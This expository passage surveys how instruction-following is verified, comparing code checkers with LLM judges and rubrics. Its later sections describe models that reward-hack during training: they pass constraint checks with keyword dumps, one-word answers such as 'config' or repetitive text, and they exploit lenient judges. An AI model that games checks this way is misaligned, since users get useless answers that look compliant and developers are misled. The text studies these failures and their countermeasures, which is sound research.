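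The boundary a classifier learns has no exact definition apart from the classifier itself. If a checker that forbids commas rejects a text without any, anyone can show from the rule that the checker is wrong. People can find a classifier's errors only by comparing its results with human labels, which gives an error rate rather than a proof that it is correct.

A language model used as a judge is also a classifier, but developers don't have to retrain it for each constraint. A developer writes a question such as "Does this reply admit fault?" and the model answers yes or no. The boundary between yes and no depends on the model's weights and settings and on the wording of the question, so Su and colleagues treat a verdict as relative to the judge that produced it. The developer still needs labelled examples to measure how often the judge is wrong.

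### Precision and recall

Su and colleagues tested judges on 820 pieces of writing, of which 391 followed their instructions completely and 429 didn't. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with a simple prompt.

| | Judge passed it | Judge failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Text followed the instruction | 389 | 2 |
| Text broke the instruction | 347 | 82 |

Precision is the share of passed texts that deserved to pass. Recall is the share of texts deserving to pass that did. Researchers often combine the two into a single number called F1, which is low if either of them is low:

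- precision = 389 / (389 + 347) = 52.9%
- recall = 389 / (389 + 2) = 99.5%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 69.1%

This judge was far too lenient. A program that passed every text without reading it would have had a precision of 47.7%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 64.6%, and the judge's 69.1% is only 4.5 points higher.

Precision also depends on what share of the texts comply. Suppose a judge passes 95% of the replies that comply and 20% of those that don't. If half of all replies comply, its precision is 83%. If only a tenth comply, the same judge's precision is 35%. A developer therefore can't assume that a precision measured on one model's replies will hold for another's.

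### What accuracy means when people disagree

Three people who get different word counts for a reply can agree on a convention and count again, but they may have only a vote to settle whether the reply is warm enough.

Suppose five readers label 100 replies, and the majority decides each label. They all agree on 80 and split three to two on the other 20. The average reader then matches the majority on all 80 clear replies and on 60% of the disputed ones, or 92 in total, so a classifier that is 92% accurate does as well as a typical reader. A classifier could score higher by matching the majority on disputed replies more often than individual readers do, but this would only show that it can predict how most of the readers labeled those replies.

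Zeng and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement. Three researchers, who didn't know which model had written each reply, labelled 100 cases with hard constraints and 100 with soft ones. For soft constraints, they rated compliance from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a pass. Their agreement, as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.89 for hard constraints and 0.72 for soft ones. Kappa is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. For pass-or-fail labels split evenly, these values would mean that two people agreed 94.5% and 86% of the time. A fourth researcher settled the cases with serious disagreement, so every case has a single label, including those the first three disputed.

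### Code and judges compared

In *VERIF*, Peng and colleagues compared code with judges on their own benchmark, IFBench, which is unrelated to the IFBench of 58 constraint types described earlier. Each item has an instruction and two replies, and the task is to choose the reply that follows the instruction better. The worse reply breaks only constraints on length, format or keywords in the "hard" items, and only constraints on style or content in the "soft" items. A language model wrote the code for each constraint.

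| Method | Hard | Soft | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge: Qwen2.5-72B | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Judge: QwQ-32B | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Guessing would get about 50% right, but many of these scores are lower, probably because ties were counted as wrong. If two replies differ only in style, code that measures length and keywords gives both the same score and chooses neither. This would explain why code scored only 13.2% on soft items. The table is therefore better evidence of which method can tell the replies apart than of how often each method's verdicts are wrong.

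The combination matched or slightly beat the better method on both kinds of item. The judges did worst on length and keywords, which code can check by counting or searching. QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, did better than the larger Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't.

Zeng and colleagues measured precision directly, using their 200 labelled cases. They also compared sending a judge all the constraints in one request with sending a separate request for each constraint.

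| Checker | Constraints per request | Precision, hard | Precision, soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | one | 96.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | all | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| QwQ-32B | all | 80.7% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | all | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | all | 71.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | one | 85.8% | 88.7% |
| QwQ-32B | one | 83.8% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | one | 82.6% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | one | 74.5% | 75.8% |

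The rules scored below 100%, as expected given the hidden conventions in such checks, but every judge scored at least 10 points lower than the rules on hard constraints. The judges were about equally precise on hard and soft constraints, so code's advantage on hard constraints comes from its own precision there.

With about 100 cases of each kind, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The table also leaves out recall, and a judge that rejected almost every case could still have high precision.

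Separate requests improved the three open models' results by 3 to 9 points. Zeng and colleagues think a judge tends to overlook violations when it has to check many constraints at once. They then trained small specialist judges, one each for style, structure and semantic constraints, on verdicts from Gemini 3.0 Pro. Specialists with 4 billion parameters reached a precision of 91.3%, compared with 79.5% for the much larger Qwen3-32B. But the correct labels in this test also came from Gemini 3.0 Pro, so the result shows that the specialists copied its judgments well, including any that people would disagree with.

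### Choosing between code and a judge

If code is better for some constraints and judges for others, something has to decide which constraint goes where. IFEval's developers avoided the problem by keeping only instructions that code can check. Su and colleagues' system, NSVIF, has a language model make the decision for every new instruction. Take the request "Write 10 funny poems", which is an example in their prompt:

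1. The model lists the constraints: there are exactly ten poems, and each poem is funny.
2. It writes a logical formula that combines them. Here both must hold, so the formula is c₁ ∧ c₂.
3. It decides whether each constraint is for code or for a judge. The prompt reserves code for constraints that a simple Python function can easily check, and sends ambiguous ones to the judge. The number of poems goes to code and the humour goes to the judge.
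4. It writes a Python program for each code constraint and a yes-or-no question for each judge constraint. If a program crashes, the model normally gets three chances to repair it, after which a judge takes over that constraint.
5. The system runs the programs, puts the questions to the judge, and gives all the verdicts to a solver. The solver works out whether the formula is true, and the system reports which constraints failed.

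Step 3 is itself semantic, because whether a short program could check a constraint depends on what the constraint means. If the model wrongly sends a word limit to the judge, the judge may estimate the length instead of counting, as GPT-4.1 often did. If it wrongly sends a topic constraint to code, the program can only check a proxy for the topic.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, often made the second mistake. It listed all the constraints correctly for 734 of the 820 instructions, but in 508 it put at least one in the wrong category. In one case it checked the topic of a text by searching for the word "education". That test could reject an essay about teachers using tablets in their classrooms, and it would accept a complaint about junk mail from "Global Education Ltd". With GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF's recall was 24.5%, so it rejected about three-quarters of the texts that complied. Its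 F1 was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% when the same model judged each text as a whole.

Stronger models did much better. The table compares five methods, all using GPT-4.1.

| Method | False passes | False failures | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 347 | 2 | 69.1% |
| Judge with an automatically improved prompt | 41 | 173 | 67.1% |
| Judge that plays several roles in a debate | 117 | 60 | 78.9% |
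| NSVIF with a judge for every constraint | 81 | 49 | 84.0% |
| NSVIF | 23 | 18 | 94.8% |

The improved prompt cut the judge's total errors from 349 to 214, but the judge's F1 fell slightly because it became stricter and rejected 173 compliant texts. Splitting the instruction into constraints and combining the verdicts with a solver raised F1 from 69.1% to 84.0%, and using code where possible added another 10.8 points.

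We can learn little from these results about how well NSVIF judges meaning. Su and colleagues produced the faulty texts by removing a code-checkable constraint from the instruction and having GPT-4.1 follow the rest. The benchmark's only constraints on meaning are tone and topic, which they chose because people disagree least about them. NSVIF could therefore score well mainly by catching wrong word counts and missing keywords.

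All 23 false passes happened because GPT-4.1 changed the text while copying it into the program or question meant to check it. The altered text followed the instruction, although the original didn't. A system could prevent this by sending the stored text directly to the checker. Of the 18 false failures, 12 were wrong verdicts about tone or topic, which are harder to fix.

NSVIF is also expensive. With GPT-4.1, it read about 130 million tokens to check the 820 texts, 160 times as many as the plain judge.

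### Rubrics

A developer can often make a judge's task easier by replacing one broad requirement with a rubric, a list of narrow questions. For "apologise without admitting fault", the shop might ask:

- Does the reply say that the shop is sorry?
- Does it state that the shop caused the damage?
- Does it suggest that different packing would have prevented the damage?
- Does it mention any change to the shop's packing since the complaint?

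The last question settles the dispute about "We have since changed our boxes", because the shop has now decided not to allow such a sentence. The rubric supplies part of the missing specification. The answers still depend on meaning, but readers are more likely to agree on them.

Narrow questions can also separate the part of a constraint that needs a judge from the part that code can handle. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) contains 707 instructions for agents, with an average of 11.9 constraints each, and checks every constraint with code, a judge or both. For "The abstract should be no less than 100 words", a model finds the abstract and code counts its words. If a constraint applies only under some condition, the evaluation first checks whether the condition holds. GPT-4o chose the method for each constraint and wrote the scripts, and people then reviewed its choices. This review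 was a sensible precaution, because GPT-4o-mini often misrouted constraints.

**Writing questions that a judge can answer.** *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts wrote 1,559 criteria for 75 prompts. An expert drafts a criterion, grades a sample reply by hand, and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the expert looks for ambiguity in the criterion's wording. The expert then edits the reply to change the correct verdict, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

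One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge failed a poem for containing "his heart". The expert rewrote the criterion to specify the repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words, which fixed the problem. For questions of fact, the experts put the right answer into the criterion, so the judge only has to compare two texts.

Splitting can go too far, and a criterion can be easy to judge but wrong. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a user who writes a fluent Spanish summary of an economics article and asks for help improving their Spanish. A criterion based only on the literal request might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. The judge could apply that criterion perfectly and still reward a reply that is useless to the user.

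The authors work for Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such rubrics are worth their cost. Their procedure is a reasonable way to find ambiguous wording, but a judge that gets two versions of one reply right may still get many other replies wrong. They cite an earlier study of judges' accuracy, in which a judge trained specially on rubrics reached an F1 of 0.728 against human labels, compared with 0.515 for an ordinary judge.

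A judge's errors also add up over a long rubric. The prompts in Mehta and colleagues' dataset have a median of 19 criteria. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a reply meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect reply passes all 19 only 38% of the time. Its average score would still be about 95%. A noisy judge therefore does much less harm when the developer scores replies by the share of criteria met than when the developer fails a reply for missing any one criterion.

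In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 5,335 constraints from four sets of instructions. One example asks for advice in three points, with at most 12 words in each and a logical flow between them. The points in the sample reply have 14, 14 and 15 words. Code can detect that they exceed the limit, but a judge is needed to assess the logical flow.

Of the 5,335 constraints, 1,275 were labeled "not followed". People labeled three of the sets, and code labeled the fourth. The researchers calculated F1 twice, once for finding the constraints that the reply had followed and once for those it hadn't. The table shows averages over the four sets when the judge received all the constraints together. For comparison, it also includes a program that marks every constraint as followed.

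| Judge | F1 for "followed" | F1 for "not followed" |
|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 86.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.4% | 62.8% |
| o4-mini | 93.4% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 77.4% |
| IF-CRITIC | 93.8% | 79.4% |

The first column makes the judges look better than they are, because most constraints were followed and even a useless judge scores 86.2%. The second column measures how well they catch violations, which is usually why a developer wants a judge. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.2% on this measure for the set labelled by code, and between 65.5% and 80.8% for the sets labelled by people. This is consistent with judges doing best where a constraint has a definite answer, although the sets also differed in other ways. More recent models still miss violations in difficult material. GPT-6 Astra found every defect in only about a third of the faulty Lean translations described earlier.

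Wen and colleagues trained IF-CRITIC, a judge with 14 billion parameters, on critiques by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They collected five critiques of each reply, used two other models to look for mistakes in them, and used code to correct critiques that involved length. They discarded a constraint when fewer than three-quarters of the remaining critiques agreed about it. Leaving out the length correction hurt the finished judge more than leaving out any other filtering step, so even a judge built to assess meaning benefited from having code do the counting during its training.

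Wen and colleagues also disagree with Zeng and colleagues about whether a model should check one constraint at a time. In Wen and colleagues' tests, models that reason at length usually did slightly better when they saw all the constraints together, and other models did better with separate requests. QwQ-32B's average F1 was 80.1% with the constraints together and 79.2% with them separate. In Zeng and colleagues' test, its precision improved when it saw them one at a time. The two studies used different prompts, data and measures, so a developer would have to test both methods on their own constraints.

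### Judging research proposals

The constraints so far have been fairly concrete. People usually agree about whether a text is optimistic, and the text contains everything a judge needs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could make a much less definite judgment about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preference 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models at other tasks, were close to chance.

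Most of the work went into obtaining meaningful labels. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, and ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is too close to chance for the labels to distinguish a good judge from random guessing.

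After the discussions, agreement reached 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimated human agreement on these at 77%, using scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

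The gap between 60% and 77% was therefore measured on the clearest cases, and it is uncertain. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the models are hard to rank. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time might have changed both numbers. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but the other models didn't improve consistently.

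Baig and colleagues found two biases that help explain the low scores. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original research question, although their instructions included the researchers' rubric, which warns against this. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

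Examples of the experts' preferences helped some models but not others. Models given examples often relied on shortcuts in their explanations, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. A boundary learned this way may match the labelers' preferences without capturing what makes a proposal good.

TASTE doesn't show that judges are nearly useless for tone or topic, because the quality of a proposal depends partly on what would happen if somebody carried out the research. Neither the researchers nor the models could read that in the text, so the labels are expert predictions. In the terms used for the kettle reply, quality is partly a property of effect.

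*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested a related skill, choosing between courses of action in long tasks. The 14 models averaged between 50.8% and 58.1% in three of the four categories, and 35.9% in the fourth, where they had to recognise an engineering mistake before the agent that made it did. Each question appeared in two presentations, one the reverse of the other. Claude Opus 5 was right both times on 254 of the 502 questions, wrong both times on 197, and right only once on 51. Averaging its answers over the two presentations would therefore not have removed most of its errors.

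## What training against a checker reveals

A developer can use a checker to train a model as well as to test it. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced a training stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks such as maths problems. The model earns a reward only if a program confirms its answer. For instructions with checkable constraints, a common version of this method takes several replies to the same prompt and computes an advantage for each, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ, where rᵢ is the reply's reward and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

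Suppose the shop trains a model to answer the customer with the kettle, and the only check is for commas.

| Reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| ten-sentence apology without commas | 1 | +1 |
| ten-sentence apology with one comma | 0 | −1 |
| ten-sentence apology with three commas | 0 | −1 |
| "Sorry." | 1 | +1 |

Training reinforces "Sorry." as strongly as the full apology without commas, and it discourages two good apologies. Short replies also pass more often. If each sentence has a 10% chance of containing a comma, a one-sentence reply passes 90% of the time and a ten-sentence reply passes 35% of the time. So the model's replies get shorter over training, although nobody asked for this.

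This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without getting better at what the developer wanted. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that if an agent with limited resources maximises an incomplete measure and settles on a final state, everything the measure omits ends up at its minimum. The proof assumes that more of each measured quality always increases the score, but a reply that passes a pass-or-fail check can't score any higher on it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training against checkers must destroy everything they don't check, and the damage has to be measured.

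### Higher scores and worse answers

Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model on ordinary requests with several checkable constraints added to each. They tested it on IFEval, on the unfamiliar constraints of IFBench, and on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges replies to general requests.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
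| Checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers and a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training with checkers alone made the model much better at following constraints, including types it hadn't been trained on. It lost only one or two points on tests of school maths and general knowledge, but over a third of its AlpacaEval score.

In one of their examples, the question is how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. The answer must have at least 972 words and six highlighted sections, use "interview" at least five times, and include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model's answer repeats those five words in bold over and over and never mentions a price.

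Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a constraint conflicts with the task. For example, nobody can write a good tiramisu recipe without repeating a word. But most AlpacaEval requests have no such constraints, so such conflicts can't explain the fall on AlpacaEval.

The preference reward comes from a second model, which scores how good a reply is in general. If V is the reward from the checkers and S is the second model's score, the final reward is

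- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7,
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7,
- V if V ≤ 0.

Suppose there is one constraint, worth 1 point. A good answer that meets it now earns 2 points, a list of keywords that meets it earns 0.5, and a good answer that misses it earns nothing. The keyword list therefore still scores higher than a good answer that breaks the constraint with one stray comma. This reward restored most of the AlpacaEval score, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5.

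### Answers with almost no content

A benchmark that uses only checkers can't detect this kind of damage. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran leading models on IFBench and had three language models judge how well each answer dealt with the request. The judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed IFBench's check but got 2.00 from the judges. Models with higher constraint scores tended to give lower-quality answers.

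They then trained models in five settings: two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. With checkers as the only reward, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

Difficult constraints explain only part of that fall. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where a model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards. But it also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both times, even though the model could already meet those constraints with better answers. One prompt asked the model to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. The model passed with a three-sentence explanation before training, and with the single word "config" afterwards.

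These quality scores also come from a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is instructed to give one score covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. Since depth counts, the judge may mark down some short answers that would have satisfied a user. But the models didn't train against this judge, so they couldn't learn its weaknesses, and anyone can see without a judge that "config" explains nothing. The direction of the change is therefore much more certain than its size.

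### A bonus for likely answers

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the checkers leave out. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the answer. Then

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one with the largest product of the other two terms. The first, p(c | y, x), is the probability that the answer meets the constraints, and the checkers stand in for it. The second, p(y | x), is the probability of the answer given the request alone. The checkers' reward doesn't include this term, so training can make it very small. For example, "Config" is a very unlikely reply to someone who asks what a function does.

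A language model can estimate the second term, because it assigns a probability to every token. Yoon and colleagues take the average log-likelihood per token,

ℓ(y) = (1/n) × Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and π is the model as it was before training. They use it in a method called CALIF:

1. Before training, the model answers the request with its constraints and then the request alone.
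2. The program computes ℓ for both answers, leaving the constraints out of the prompt each time. This gives a lower value, ℓ₀, and normally a higher one, ℓ₁.
3. During training, an answer with ℓ below ℓ₀ earns only the checkers' reward.
4. An answer between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ earns a bonus of 0.1 as well, if it has met at least one constraint.
5. An answer above ℓ₁ earns nothing.

Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and kept quality at 4.59, slightly above where it started. Training with checkers alone raised constraint satisfaction more than twice as much, but some of that gain came from answers like "config". On three other benchmarks, which also test style, content and usefulness, models trained with CALIF beat the originals in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained with checkers alone did so in 14.

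The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, shows what each part of the method does.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Average ℓ | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
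| Bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

The answers in the last row were the worst, even though the model assigned them the highest probability. They were long and repetitive. Only 17.7% of their pairs of neighbouring tokens were distinct, compared with 71.3% before training.

The likelihood condition "ℓ is at least −1.5" is a property of form, not meaning, like a threshold on a classifier's score. It also fails the paraphrase test. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even where they express the same concept, so an answer can become less likely when a writer swaps one word for a synonym.

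Likelihood is useful as a proxy for meaning. A model trained on human writing gives low probability to replies that have nothing to do with the request, so a very low ℓ is a warning sign. A high ℓ is weaker evidence, because a model without the kettle's arrival date may give a reply with the wrong refund deadline as much probability as one with the right deadline.

When the score is average log-likelihood, a model can raise it by repeating itself, without telling the reader anything new. Suppose it writes a 20-token sentence with an average log-likelihood of −2 per token, then repeats the sentence four times. The 80 repeated tokens are easy to predict, so they average −0.1. The average for the whole answer rises to (20 × −2 + 80 × −0.1) / 100 = −0.48, and further repetition would raise it more.

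Researchers had found the same problem in text generation years earlier. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that models assign high probability to repetitive loops, while people choose less predictable words that carry more information. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), a model that always chose the most likely next token repeated 43% of its short word sequences, compared with 0.5% in human text. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that people generally preferred more likely sentences, but the most likely ones were surprisingly poor.

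*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) offers a possible explanation for CALIF's two limits. Good text tends to have a log-likelihood close to the average for text that the model produces, and text far above or below that average tends to be worse. The models in these studies are old, but Yoon and colleagues' last row shows that a newer model can still learn to exploit likelihood.

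### Training against a judge

Developers can also train a model on constraints that need a judge. In *TinyJudge*, Zeng and colleagues split a training set into hard constraints, which code checked, and soft constraints, which Qwen3-32B judged. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on each part and on both together.

| Training data | IFEval | CFBench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.46 | 44 | 51.56 |
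| Soft only | 77.82 | 47 | 55.18 |
| Hard only | 80.78 | 49 | 57.85 |
| Both | 78.37 | 51 | 57.26 |

In *Precision over Diversity*, an earlier paper from the same group, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the soft-only model earned about 4% more reward during training than the hard-only model but did about 2% worse on the tests. They conclude that the soft-only model learned to exploit the judge's biases.

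The training curves alone don't establish this, because the two models earned their rewards on different constraints, and the soft (judged) ones may have been easier to satisfy. Three of the five benchmarks contain only hard constraints, which favours the hard-only model. The soft-only model still improved on the untrained one overall, and the model trained on both kinds did best on CFBench, which mixes them. Training on soft constraints therefore helped, but less than its reward suggested.

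*Precision over Diversity* gives more direct evidence that the judge was too lenient. When Qwen3-32B had to check all of a reply's soft constraints at once, it caught only 20.9% of the replies that people had failed. Code caught 81.2% of the failures on hard constraints. The researchers then trained a model on hard constraints but passed some replies at random, whatever the checker returned. Random passes at a rate of up to 10% did no harm, but higher rates lowered the test scores. When these errors were about as frequent as the judge's, the model trained only on hard constraints did no better on IFEval than the one trained only on soft constraints.

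A judge's errors can be worse than random ones, because a model can learn to cause them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a checker's scores helps good and bad replies equally often, so it largely cancels out over many replies. A bias, such as a preference for long answers, rewards the same feature every time, so training reinforces that feature.

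Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions, with one language model judging each reply against a rubric. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and had three stronger models recheck them on the same replies. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these judgments that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Because every judge saw the same replies and criteria, this is better evidence of exploitation than a comparison of two training curves.

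Most of the judge's errors came from reading replies too generously. It gave full credit for half of a two-part requirement, for a point the reply never made, or for a reply that was merely on the right topic. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a heart procedure. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

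Fan and Yoon tested how often this happens. They took 1,000 replies that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only general remarks were deleted, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore made the judges give credit less often, but the effect was far smaller than it should have been.

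### Exact about too little, inexact about more

A checker that tests comma use exactly can still give full marks to a shop's reply to a complaint that says only "Sorry." A judge asked whether the reply apologises covers more of what the shop wants, but it may accept "We take complaints like yours very seriously", which contains no apology. In both cases the model learns to produce the easiest text that earns the reward. A developer can often predict that text by reading a checker's code, but with a judge has to look for it by comparing the verdicts with those of people or stronger judges.

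A more accurate judge doesn't remove the problem, because a rubric, like a checker, can omit requirements. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step to make rubrics harder to exploit. This stops a model from relying on the same few criteria throughout training, but it doesn't add requirements missing from the rubric.

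A judge can also catch bad replies that checkers miss, and vice versa. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward only if a reply passes all its checks and a language model judges that it does what the user intended. Under this rule a list of keywords earns nothing, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' formula gives it half a point. But a good reply also earns nothing if either the checkers or the judge wrongly reject it.

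To measure the effect, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions that invite shortcuts. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`, and a simple pattern match detects models that copy the placeholder. When code did all the checking during training, models took such shortcuts on up to 65.7% of the traps. The researchers report that the intent check cut the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. They never use the traps as a reward, because the traps also check form and a model could easily learn to avoid those patterns.
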